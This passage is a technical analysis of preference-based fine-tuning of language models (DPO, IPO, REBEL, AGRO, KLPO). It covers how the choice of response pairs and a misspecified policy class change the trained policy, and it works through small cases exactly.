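The analogy is limited because Shimodaira's population is fixed before the fit begins, as in a sample survey, whereas a policy is judged on the responses it produces, which change with $\theta$.

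### Logistic losses are projections too

Gopalan and colleagues prove a parallel result for DPO's logistic loss. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $n(x,y,y')$ be the number of comparisons of $y$ with $y'$ at prompt $x$. Their Proposition 1 states that the implicit reward of the policy DPO finds is

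$$\arg\min_{g}\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;d_{\rm KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(g(y)-g(y')\big)\Big),$$

where $g$ ranges over the implicit rewards of the class and $d_{\rm KL}$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the stated probabilities. The proof takes a few lines. The expected logistic loss on a pair is this divergence plus the entropy of the rater's choice, and the policy has no influence on the entropy. Because the counts are indexed by prompt as well as by response, they weight prompts too.

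The result assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, so neither more labels from the same pairs nor a better optimizer would remove the dependence on the counts. In the three-response class, this dependence can reverse the order of the two best answers.

Replacing the divergence with $\big([g(y)-g(y')]-[r(y)-r(y')]\big)^2$ gives the pairwise squared loss with the same pair weights. The surface, the point off it and the counts stay the same, but the distance changes in three ways.

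- **Clear-cut pairs count for less under DPO.** A small error $\varepsilon$ in the fitted gap costs about $\tfrac12p(1-p)\varepsilon^2$, where $p$ is the rater's preference probability. This is 14 times less for a reward gap of 4 than for a tie. The squared loss charges $\varepsilon^2$ in both cases.
- **Direction matters under DPO.** If the true gap is 4, a fitted gap of 2 costs 0.073 and a fitted gap of 6 costs 0.020. The squared loss is 4 for both.
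- **Large errors matter more under the squared loss.** It grows with the square of the error, while the logistic cost eventually grows only linearly.

Two developers with identical pairs, rewards and policy classes can therefore obtain different policies if they use different losses. In the five-response case, with the shortest answer drawn 60% of the time, the squared loss gives $\theta=0.50$ and DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels gives $\theta=0.30$. DPO's policy is closer to the best policy here, but the proposition doesn't guarantee this in other cases.

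### Labels that no score can produce

A limited policy class isn't the only source of misspecification. If the developer scores each response separately, every label is a difference between two scores. A judge who sees both responses at once can give a label $T(y,y')$, positive if $y$ is better, that isn't the difference of any score. Scores must cancel around every triangle:

$$T(a,b)+T(b,c)+T(c,a)=0 .$$

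Rock-paper-scissors preferences violate this rule. Suppose each comparison has a label of 1 in favor of the winner. The labels add up to 3 around the cycle in the winning direction, whereas the differences in any score add up to 0. No policy can therefore match these labels, however flexible the model, and there is no reward from which to define $\pi^*$ or the return.

The squared loss still has an optimum. Write $s(y)$ for the implicit reward of an unrestricted policy and draw both responses independently from $\mu$. Differentiating the loss with respect to $s(y)$ and using $T(y,y')=-T(y',y)$ gives

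$$s(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[s]=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\,T(y,y') .$$

The mean of $s$ is a free constant, so we can set it to zero. The optimal score of a response is then its average label against a random draw from the sampler, $s_\mu(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}T(y,y')$, and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}\exp(s_\mu/\beta)$. The sampler affects this policy when the labels are cyclic, but not when they come from a reward $r$. In that case the average label is $r(y)$ minus the mean reward under $\mu$, which is a constant that normalization removes.

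With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$:

| Sampler (rock, paper, scissors) | $s_\mu$ | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0, 0.4, −0.4 | 32%, 47%, 21% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 21%, 32%, 47% |

Training moves the policy towards paper when the sampler mostly draws rock, and towards scissors when it mostly draws paper. IPO's target depends on its sampler because of the same average. Its mean label is the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, minus one half.

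Labels can fail the triangle rule without forming a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with a label of 1, the order is consistent, but the triangle rule requires the last label to be 2. Under an even sampler, the fitted gaps are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Other samplers change these gaps, but every sampler with full support keeps A ahead of B and B ahead of C. A cycle is worse because the response that ranks first depends on the sampler.

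Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the failure with what they call the triangle-curl. To compute it, they draw three responses independently from the sampler, add the labels around the triangle, square the sum and average over draws. In their paper, $T$ is the log-odds of the rater's preference. They prove that $s_\mu$ gives the closest score difference to $T$ in mean square, and that the remaining mean squared error is exactly one third of the triangle-curl. For rock-paper-scissors with an even sampler, three draws are all different with probability 2/9, and the squared sum is then 9. The triangle-curl is therefore 2 and the remaining error is 2/3.

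DPO's optimum under these labels isn't generally $s_\mu$, but its excess loss can be bounded. The lowest logistic loss the class can reach exceeds the lowest loss of any predictor by at most one eighth of the class's squared distance from $s_\mu$, plus 1/24 of the triangle-curl. A larger network can shrink the first term but doesn't change the second. In the even-sampler case, the bound is 0.083 for an unrestricted policy, and the actual excess is 0.074. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess, proportional to the triangle-curl, which holds if both the true and the fitted preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

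Whether the triangle-curl equals zero depends only on the underlying preferences, as long as the sampler has full support. Its size also depends on the sampler, because the average runs over sampled responses, so the paper's description of the triangle-curl as depending only on preferences is wrong about its size. When the sampler draws rock 60% of the time instead of a third of the time, the chance of three different responses falls from 22.2% to 14.4%, and the triangle-curl falls from 2 to 1.30, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

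In practice, both kinds of misspecification may be present. The squared loss then splits into the distance from the policy's implicit reward to $s_\mu$ and an error that no policy can reduce. For a log-linear class and independent pairs, the optimum is $\beta\theta_\mu=\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi,s_\mu)$. Changing the sampler changes both $s_\mu$ and the distances used to project it onto the policy class.

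## On-policy, reference-sampled and mixed-source pairs compared

A developer can draw responses from the reference policy, the policy in training, an older dataset, or a mix of these. When the labels come from a reward, this choice affects a misspecified fit only by changing how much weight each error gets.

### Reference-sampled pairs

If both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference, half the pairwise squared loss is $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}(f_\theta)$. The error at each response is therefore weighted by that response's probability under the reference, regardless of its reward.

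Suppose a prompt has two common responses with a reward of 0, each with a reference probability of almost one half, and a third response with a reward of 5 and a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. With $\beta=0.5$, the tilt multiplies the odds of the third response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the target gives it 69%. Two very different policies have the same loss:

| Policy | Half the loss | KL-regularized return lost |
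|---|---|---|
| Untrained reference | 0.0025 | 0.58 |
| Target, except that the gap between the two common responses is off by 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |

If a limited class can correct only one of these errors, the loss is the same whichever one it corrects, even though one error reduces return about 700 times as much as the other.

This weighting does little harm when the regularization is strong. In a log-linear class, setting the gradient of the KL-regularized return to zero gives

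$$\beta\theta=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi,r).$$

This is the least-squares formula for pairs, except that the responses come from the optimal policy. When $\beta$ is large, $\theta$ is of order $1/\beta$, so the policy stays close to the reference and its covariances differ from the reference's by order $1/\beta$. The two optima therefore differ only by order $1/\beta^2$.

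Gopalan and colleagues derive the same first-order optimum for smooth policy classes, starting from the return. They expand the reward term to first order around the reference weights $\theta_0$ and the KL penalty to second order, which gives

$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac1\beta F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}^\top\big].$$

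The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how fast the policy's probabilities change with its weights. The update is a natural policy gradient step. The score averages to zero under the reference, so for a single prompt $F$ is the covariance of the score, and the other factor is the covariance of the score with the reward. The formula is therefore the regression on reference-sampled pairs, with the score as the feature vector.

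Other samplers don't share this property, even at large $\beta$. To first order, the change in expected reward after fitting pairs from $\mu$ is

$$\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}(\phi,r)^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\phi,r).$$

This can be negative only if $\mu$ differs from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, as it must in the three-response example where DPO lowers the average reward. Gopalan and colleagues describe that example's pairs as draws from the reference, which is uniform, but they make A–C pairs far more common than the rest. Independent draws from a uniform reference would produce all three kinds of pair equally often.

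AuxDPO, the proposed remedy, adds a free variable for each response to the loss and requires these variables to be uncorrelated with the score under the reference. The variables absorb the part of the reward that the policy class cannot represent, so the enlarged model fits exactly and the pair counts no longer affect the result. For large $\beta$, that result is the first-order optimum above. In practice, AuxDPO estimates the constraint from the training responses, so it imposes the intended constraint only if those responses come from the reference.

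The match between reference-sampled pairs and the return breaks down as the tilt grows. With one feature, let $w$ be the reference-sampled value of $\beta\theta$ and $h$ the part of the reward that this fit leaves over. Expanding the covariances one order further gives, at the best policy in the class,

$$\beta\theta\approx w\left(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[(\phi-\bar\phi)^2h]}{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}(\phi)}\right).$$

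The correction is large when $\beta$ is small or when the leftover reward is large at responses with extreme features. In the three-response class with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the two values of $\theta$ are −0.050 and −0.053 at $\beta=10$, but −0.5 and −0.995 at $\beta=1$.

A developer can keep the tilt weak by updating the policy in small steps and resetting the reference to the current policy after each step. REBEL does this when both responses come from the current policy and the learning rate is small, because the current policy is then also the reference.

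### On-policy pairs

On-policy pairs come from the policy in training, but the gradient treats the sampler as fixed. Training draws a batch, takes a gradient step on it, and draws the next batch from the updated policy. At the moment of the step, $\mu=\pi_\theta$. The score has mean zero under the policy's own distribution, so the covariance in the general gradient becomes a plain average:

$$\nabla_\theta L_\mu\Big|_{\mu=\pi_\theta}=4\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[f_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

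Now differentiate the reverse KL:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}+\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[f_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Comparing the two results gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_\mu\Big|_{\mu=\pi_\theta}=4\beta^2\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=-4\beta\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta).$$

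Each small step on fresh on-policy pairs moves the weights in the direction that raises the KL-regularized return fastest. This holds in any smooth policy class, even one that doesn't contain the target. If training converges in the interior of the class, it converges to a stationary point of the return. Training on pairs from a fixed sampler generally doesn't guarantee this.

This result comes from variational inference, which approximates an intractable distribution with the nearest member of a simpler family. *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) defines the log-variance loss as half the variance, under any sampler, of the log ratio between the approximation and the true distribution. Its Proposition 1 states that the gradient of this loss equals that of the reverse KL if the sampler is set equal to the approximation after differentiating. With $\pi^*$ as the true distribution,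 the loss for one prompt is $L_\mu/(4\beta^2)$.

Richter and colleagues also show that the batch version is an older estimator, the policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline. For a single pair, the gradient of the squared difference is

$$2\beta\,\big(f(y)-f(y')\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\big),$$

so each response provides the baseline for the other. On-policy pairwise regression and this form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty are the same update in expectation. They differ only when the samples are stale.

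The sampler has to be updated often. In the five-response case, with rewards of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, the best policy in the class is the reference, at $\theta=0$. If training starts at $\theta=0.5$, the policy mostly produces long answers, and the shorter of these have higher rewards. With the reference fixed and $\beta=1$, fitting this first batch to convergence therefore moves the policy to $\theta=-0.70$. If each later batch is also fitted to convergence before the next is drawn, the next two fits give 0.99 and −1.39, and the sequence eventually alternates between about 2.7 and −2.7. At those values, 93% of the probability is on a single answer, either the longest or the shortest, and both have a reward of 0. Small steps with fresh samples would converge to $\theta=0$. Gao and colleagues raised the concern that repeated updates with a fixed reference can oscillate, as they do in this example.

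On-policy pairs can also give little weight to a good response that the policy rarely produces. If training starts from the reference, the first on-policy batch has the same distribution as a reference-sampled one, and in the rare-response example only 1 pair in 5,000 contains the response with a reward of 5. Once the policy makes that response more likely, on-policy pairs contain it more often, while its share of reference-sampled pairs doesn't change.

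### Differentiating through the sampler

The variance under the policy's own distribution, $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(f_\theta)$, depends on $\theta$ through both the residual and the sampler. Its full gradient, with $m$ the mean residual, is

$$2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(f_\theta-m)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(f_\theta-m)^2\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The first term is the reverse-KL gradient multiplied by $2\beta^2$. The second comes from the sampler. Descending it lowers the probability of any response with a large residual, even one whose probability is already too low. If the variance is small, the second term outweighs the first at responses where $f_\theta-m$ is below about $-2\beta$, which means the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi^*$ is less than about $e^{-2}$ of its typical value.

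In the two-response case, the target gives A a probability of 73%, where the variance is zero. The variance also approaches zero as the policy approaches always giving the same response, because a response the policy never produces contributes nothing, however wrong its probability. The variance is 0.92 when A has a probability of 10% and 0.31 at 1%. Descent on the full gradient reaches the target only if A starts between about 14% and 96%; otherwise it leads to a policy that always gives the same response. With the sampler held fixed in each gradient, descent reaches the target from every starting point.

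Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, propose AGRO, whose on-policy version includes both terms. They prove that $\pi^*$ is the only global minimum among policies with the same support as the reference, and conclude that following either the full gradient or its first term leads to $\pi^*$. The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow for the full gradient. The theorem excludes collapsed policies, but descent can keep approaching them while staying within the set the theorem covers.

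Tang and colleagues also show that both terms are of order $\beta^2$, so a small $\beta$ doesn't make the extra term negligible. An ordinary implementation leaves this term out because sampled tokens are discrete and automatic differentiation computes no derivative through the sampling step. The term appears only if the developer adds it.

### Importance weights for stale samples

Large training systems rarely have truly on-policy data. Separate machines generate responses with a copy of the model that is already some steps old, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) treats a mismatch between generation and training as inevitable in practice. Importance weighting corrects for it. If the samples come from $\mu$ and $w=\pi_\theta/\mu$ is the likelihood ratio of the whole response, Zhang gives the identity

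$$-\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,f_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Zhang derives this with $\mu$ as the reference too, but the identity holds for any fixed reference. A program can obtain this gradient by multiplying each squared residual by $w$ and treating $w$ as a constant while differentiating. Differentiating $w$ as well brings back the extra term that can cause collapse. For pairs, $w$ is the product of the two responses' ratios.

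The correction can be very noisy. A batch of $n$ weighted responses is roughly as informative as $n/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ equally weighted ones, and $w$ is a product of per-token ratios. Suppose these ratios are independent and the mismatch is small, with each ratio having a mean square of 1.01. For responses of 500 tokens, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=1.01^{500}\approx145$, so 1,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 7 equally weighted ones. Weighted pairs are even noisier, because the product of two independent weights has a mean square of about 21,000. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, limits the ratios by clipping them, but Zhang notes that this biases the update.

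Zhang's alternative is to drop the weight and fit the residual on the stale samples. This reduces noise because the update has no large multipliers. In a limited class, however, it also changes the approximation error, because the fit uses the stale sampler's weighting instead of the current policy's. An intermediate weight, such as a fractional power of $w$, is a possible compromise, as it was in Shimodaira's problem.

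The weight can safely be omitted from the squared loss but not from an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty. When Tang and colleagues ran both on a small problem with an unrestricted policy and data from the reference, only the policy trained with the squared loss converged to $\pi^*$.

The two-response case with $\beta=1$ shows why. Let $p$ be the probability of A. The unweighted reward term raises A's logit at a constant rate of 0.25, because the samples never change. The KL penalty lowers it at a rate of $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which never exceeds 0.224, so the logit keeps rising and the policy ends up always answering A. On the same samples, the squared loss moves the logit in proportion to $1-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when $p$ is at its correct value of 73%.

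Subtracting a baseline also has a different effect on stale data. Tang and colleagues point out that the score no longer averages to zero under the sampler, so the mean residual in the gradient is part of the objective, and subtracting it changes the optimum. With on-policy data, the mean residual would only add noise to the gradient.

### Pairs from two sources

Developers often combine fresh samples with an older dataset, and how they pair the responses matters as much as which sources they use. At one prompt, let the residual have mean $m_1$ and variance $V_1$ under one source, and mean $m_2$ and variance $V_2$ under the other, and let $D=m_1-m_2$. Suppose the sources share no responses and the policy's only error is to make every response in the older dataset too unlikely by the same factor. Then both variances are zero, and the whole error appears in $D$.

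- **Cross-source pairs** take one response from each source. The draws are independent, so $f-f'$ has mean $D$ and variance $V_1+V_2$, and its expected square is $V_1+V_2+D^2$.
- **Pooled pairs** take both responses from an equal mixture. A quarter of the pairs then lie within the first source and contribute $2V_1$ on average, a quarter lie within the second and contribute $2V_2$, and half are cross-source. The total is $V_1+V_2+\tfrac12D^2$.
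- **Separate pairs** never cross. Half lie within each source, and the expected square is $\tfrac12(2V_1)+\tfrac12(2V_2)=V_1+V_2$.

More generally, if a share $q$ of the pairs takes one response from each source, and the rest are within-source pairs split evenly between the two sources, the loss is $V_1+V_2+qD^2$. Any given response appears equally often in all of these datasets, so counting responses doesn't distinguish them.

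| Design | Loss if $V_1=V_2=1$ and $D=3$ | Share due to $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source | 11 | 82% |
| Pooled | 6.5 | 69% |
| Separate | 2 | 0% |

Separate pairs do not penalize $D$, so the fit can be wrong about how one source as a whole compares with the other. This is equivalent to a regression with a separate free constant for each source at each prompt. When the sources share no responses, even an unrestricted policy can have zero loss with the wrong split of probability between them, as in the earlier four-response example. When they overlap, an exact fit is still unique, but the best fit in a limited class can have a large $D$ because this slightly reduces the variances.

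With cross-source pairs, the loss includes the full $D^2$. Fitting a limited policy class then puts more weight on getting the two groups right on average, and the fitted policy may rank responses within a group badly as a result. Pooled pairs fall between single-source and cross-source pairs in this respect.

The choice of pairs alone can change the policy considerably. In the five-response case, suppose one source produces answers of 100 and 200 words equally often, and the other answers of 300 and 500 words. With $\beta=1$, pairs drawn within each source give $\theta=-1$, pooled pairs give −0.14, and cross-source pairs give 0, which is the best value in the class. The policy with $\theta=-1$ puts 64% of its probability on the shortest answer, whose reward is 0. Pairs drawn within each source never compare the shorter group with the longer one, so the fit doesn't reflect the longer group's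 higher average reward.

The sources' relative sizes also affect the loss. If the first source supplies a share $a$ of a pool, the loss is $2aV_1+2(1-a)V_2+2a(1-a)D^2$. When an old dataset makes up 90% of the pool, the coefficients are 1.8 for its variance, 0.2 for the new source's variance, and only 0.18 for $D^2$. Cross-source pairs avoid this imbalance because each pair contains one response from each source.

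### Claim 1 of REBEL

In its general form, REBEL pairs one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ with one from a base distribution $\mu$. Gao and colleagues replace the log-probability ratio by its linear approximation at the current weights and solve the resulting least-squares problem. They state in Claim 1 that the solution is a natural policy gradient step in which the Fisher information matrix and the policy gradient are both averages over the equal mixture of $\pi_t$ and $\mu$.

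At first sight, the mixture suggests pooled pairs, for which the coefficient of $D^2$ would be one half. The calculation shows that the claim is correct for cross-source pairs. Let $g=\nabla\log\pi_t$ be the score. The normal equations contain $\mathbb{E}[(g-g')(g-g')^\top]$, and the cross terms vanish because $g$ has mean zero under $\pi_t$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[gg^\top]+\mathbb{E}_\mu[gg^\top]=2\,\mathbb{E}_{\rm mix}[gg^\top].$$

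In the same way, the right-hand side $\mathbb{E}[(g-g')(r-r')]$ reduces to $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\rm mix}[gA]$, where the advantage $A$ is the reward minus its mean under $\pi_t$. The factors of 2 on each side cancel.

The three-design formula agrees with the claim. The second moment $\mathbb{E}_\mu[gg^\top]$ equals the covariance of $g$ under $\mu$ plus $\bar g\bar g^\top$, where $\bar g$ is the mean score under $\mu$, and $\bar g\bar g^\top$ is the linearized $D^2$ with coefficient 1. Pooled pairs would give a coefficient of one half and a different step, so the mixture in the claim describes the averages, not how the pairs are drawn. If $\mu=\pi_t$, then $\bar g=0$, the designs coincide, and the claim becomes the ordinary natural policy gradient.

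The claim covers one linearized step from the current policy. Training on the same batch until the regression converges generally leads to different weights, except in a log-linear class, where the approximation is exact.

### Pairs from an estimate of the target

Liu and colleagues argue that responses should come from $\pi^*$, since that is the distribution to estimate. They approximate it by rejection sampling. They draw candidates from the supervised model, which is also the reference, and accept each one with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted.

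The choice of sampler doesn't matter when the class contains $\pi^*$ and coverage is sufficient, so their statistical argument is too strong. In a limited class, sampling from $\pi^*$ has a clear effect because it weights errors by how often $\pi^*$ produces each response. In the rare-response example, half the loss of the untrained reference is 5.4 on pairs sampled from $\pi^*$ and 0.0025 on pairs sampled from the reference. But the best fit still generally differs from the policy with the highest return, because the condition for maximizing return uses covariances under the trained policy.

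A finite set of candidates limits this benefit. Liu and colleagues draw 64 candidates per prompt and keep 8. If the best response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 64 contains it only 0.6% of the time. Otherwise, the error at that response has no weight in the fit. Estimating the target this way works well if good responses are moderately likely under the reference, but poorly if they are very rare.

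Their usual settings also make the sampling distribution differ from the target of the loss. They use $\beta=0.5$ for rejection sampling and $\gamma=0.05$ as the coefficient in the loss, which is logistic or hinge, not squared. With the normalized logistic loss and Bradley–Terry labels, the policy that fits exactly is proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}e^{r/\gamma}$, and its exponent is ten times that of the distribution that the responses are sampled from.

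### The best and worst of several responses

As $\beta$ approaches zero, Liu and colleagues' sampler accepts only the highest-scoring candidates. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues instead generate five responses to each prompt, score them, and pair the best with the worst. They report that the larger reward gap helps.

The weighting depends on the responses' ranks, where a response's rank is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. Ignoring ties, ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, so every combination of ranks is equally likely for two independent draws. For the best and worst of $N$ draws, the density is proportional to $t^{N-2}$, where $t$ is the difference between the two ranks. With $N=5$, pairs at opposite extremes appear 10 times as often as among independent pairs, and pairs whose ranks differ by 0.1 appear one hundredth as often.

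A fit to best-versus-worst pairs can therefore separate the top responses from the bottom ones while poorly fitting the differences between two good responses or two mediocre ones. The best and worst responses come from the same group and are not independent, so the formula for cross-source pairs needs a covariance term. Their expected squared difference is $V_1+V_2+D^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,f')$. At the start of a REBEL round, the residual is minus the reward up to a constant, so if the reward rises linearly with rank, $D^2$ makes up 93% of the loss.

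Pairing the best responses with the worst helps if the features the policy class uses to separate them also identify the best among the good responses. For example, if reward rises with length up to a point and then falls, and nearly all the worst responses are very short, the fit will favour longer responses and miss the fall in reward beyond that point.

### Replay with a changing reference

If the reference stays fixed, the sources above change the weights but not the target. Replay, which reuses responses from older versions of the policy, can violate this condition, as it does in Zhang's KLPO. There, version $k$ of the policy, with distribution $\mu_k$, is the reference for its own responses, so their target is proportional to $\mu_ke^{r/\beta}$.

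Zhang's Proposition A.6 shows why different versions with full support never share a target. If two targets were equal, the common factor $e^{r/\beta}$ would cancel, leaving $\mu_1$ proportional to $\mu_2$. Both sum to one, so they would be the same policy.

Even an unrestricted policy therefore cannot match all the targets. In the two-response case with independent pairs, the best fit averages the targets' log-odds, weighting version $k$ by its share of the data times $\mu_k(A)\,\mu_k(B)$, because only pairs with two different responses carry information. Equal shares from the versions that produce A 50% and 90% of the time gave A a probability of 83%. That probability is 75% if the first version supplies 90% of the pairs, and 94% if it supplies 10%. A slower machine that returned older samples would change the mix, and therefore the fitted policy.

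Pairs from different sources don't have conflicting targets if they all use the same reference model. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses many machines to generate responses with delayed copies of the policy and stores them in one buffer. For each prompt, the loss compares each response's log-probability ratio, taken relative to the original model, to $r/\beta$ and estimates the unknown constant from the group's average. Apart from a constant factor, this is the pairwise squared loss on all pairs in the group. A response's target doesn't depend on when it was generated, so an unrestricted policy can fit the whole buffer exactly.

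The difference also determines which comparisons are valid. With a common reference, a group can mix responses from several versions, as in the pooled design. In KLPO, Zhang warns that pooling versions changes the residuals, so each version needs its own constant, as in the separate design. The fit then never compares responses from different versions.

When the policy class is limited, the contents of the buffer still affect the result. For each prompt, Bartoldson and colleagues choose at random whether to favour the newest responses or select by reward, and they tune the probability of each. Tuning this probability in effect chooses $\mu$. Favouring new responses brings the weighting closer to that of on-policy pairs, and selecting by high reward puts more weight on errors among the best responses found so far.

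## Small cases solved exactly

The one-parameter policy class over three responses can be solved by hand for any set of pairs. Its policies give A, B and C probabilities in the proportions $e^{\theta}:e^{-\theta}:1$. The rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the reference is uniform ($\theta=0$), and $\beta=1$ unless stated otherwise. Gopalan and colleagues use this class to prove their Proposition 3, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, which have the same differences.

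No policy in the class can rank all three responses correctly, because any policy that puts B above C ($\theta<0$) also puts A below C.

### One weight

Let $w_{AB}$, $w_{AC}$ and $w_{BC}$ be the shares of the three kinds of pair. The log-probability ratios of A and B differ by $2\theta$, those of A and C by $\theta$, and those of B and C by $-\theta$. The reward gaps are −1, 1 and 2, so the pairwise squared loss is

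$$L(\theta)=w_{AB}(2\theta+1)^2+w_{AC}(\theta-1)^2+w_{BC}(\theta+2)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta=\frac{w_{AC}-2w_{AB}-2w_{BC}}{4w_{AB}+w_{BC}+w_{AC}} .$$

This is a weighted average of the values each type of pair would give alone: −0.5 for A–B, 1 for A–C, and −2 for B–C. A–B pairs count four times as much as the others because the difference between their log-probability ratios changes twice as fast with $\theta$, and the loss squares that difference.

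| Source of the pairs | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL-regularized return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Both from the reference | −0.50 | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 | 1.121 |
| Both from the tilted target | −0.58 | 16.8% | 53.3% | 29.9% | 1.23 | 1.131 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −0.65 | 15.3% | 55.6% | 29.1% | 1.26 | 1.139 |
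| Both from the current policy | −0.995 | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 1.42 | 1.154 |
| Best and worst of five reference draws | −1.18 | 6.7% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 1.49 | 1.151 |
| Both from a sampler with A 47.5%, B 5%, C 47.5% | 0.38 | 46.5% | 21.8% | 31.8% | 0.90 | 0.853 |

In the two rows that use the current policy, $\theta$ is a fixed point, meaning that fitting pairs from the policy at that $\theta$ gives the same $\theta$. If training starts at the reference and fits each on-policy batch to convergence, $\theta$ moves through −0.50, −0.75, −0.87 and −0.94 and approaches the fixed point at −0.995. Full fits to stale batches are therefore not always harmful, although the same procedure oscillated in the five-response case.

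On-policy pairs give the highest return, as the reverse-KL gradient implies. The best-and-worst row has a higher expected reward but a lower return, because its KL penalty is larger. Five uniform draws include both B and C 74% of the time, and the selected pair is then B–C. Fitting only B–C pairs would give $\theta=-2$, so the full fit slightly overshoots the best policy.

Sampling pairs from the target $\pi^*$ gains only about a third of the possible improvement over reference-sampled pairs. The target gives A 24.5%, B 66.5% and C 9.0%. The policy class can make B common only by making A rare, so its best policy is nearly the target with A and C swapped. Pairs from the target rarely contain C, and two-thirds of the informative ones compare A with B, which keeps $\theta$ near −0.5. Among on-policy pairs, two-thirds of the informative ones compare B with C.

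### When the fit lowers the reward

The expected reward is $\pi_\theta(A)+2\pi_\theta(B)$. Since the probabilities sum to one, this equals

$$1+\pi_\theta(B)-\pi_\theta(C),$$

which is below the untrained model's reward of 1 exactly when $\theta>0$. By the formula, that happens when $w_{AC}>2(w_{AB}+w_{BC})$, so training makes the model worse once A–C pairs are more than two-thirds of the informative pairs.

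For independent draws, suppose the sampler gives B a probability of $q$ and splits the rest equally between A and C, with $s=(1-q)/2$ each. Then

$$\theta=\frac{s-4q}{s+5q},$$

which is positive when $s>4q$, or equivalently when $q<1/9$. An unequal split between A and C makes the failure harder to produce. If their probabilities are $a$ and $c$, a positive $\theta$ requires $ac>2q(a+c)$, and for a fixed $a+c$ the left side is largest when $a=c$. No independent sampler that gives B at least one-ninth of its draws can therefore lower the expected reward in this example.

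### The logistic original

In Proposition 3, Gopalan and colleagues consider DPO, which uses a logistic loss, with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and exact optimization. They prove that, for some pair counts, the trained policy favours the second-best response, makes the best response less likely than it was before training, and has a lower expected reward than the reference policy. In their proof, A–C comparisons greatly outnumber the other two kinds. If A–B comparisons dominate instead, DPO moves the policy towards B.

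The proof doesn't say how large the imbalance must be, but the derivative of the DPO loss at $\theta=0$ settles it. The loss is convex in $\theta$, so the sign of that derivative determines the sign of the solution. Each comparison contributes its feature gap times the excess of its preference probability over one half. The preference probabilities are 73.1% for A over C, 73.1% for B over A, and 88.1% for B over C, so DPO puts A first when

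$$n_{AC}>2\,n_{AB}+1.65\,n_{BC}.$$

With 100 comparisons each of A–B and B–C, 365 A–C comparisons are enough to reverse the preference under DPO, compared with more than 400 under the squared loss. For independent pairs with A and C equally likely, the preference reverses when $q<12.1\%$ under DPO and when $q<11.1\%$ under the squared loss. DPO fails slightly sooner because it gives less weight to the large reward gap between B and C.

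The proposition also requires a sufficiently large $\beta$, because Gopalan and colleagues replace the implicit reward with a linear approximation. In this class the approximation is exact up to a constant, since the difference in implicit reward between A and C is $\beta\theta$. The reversal therefore occurs at every $\beta$, and changing $\beta$ changes only the size of the reversal.

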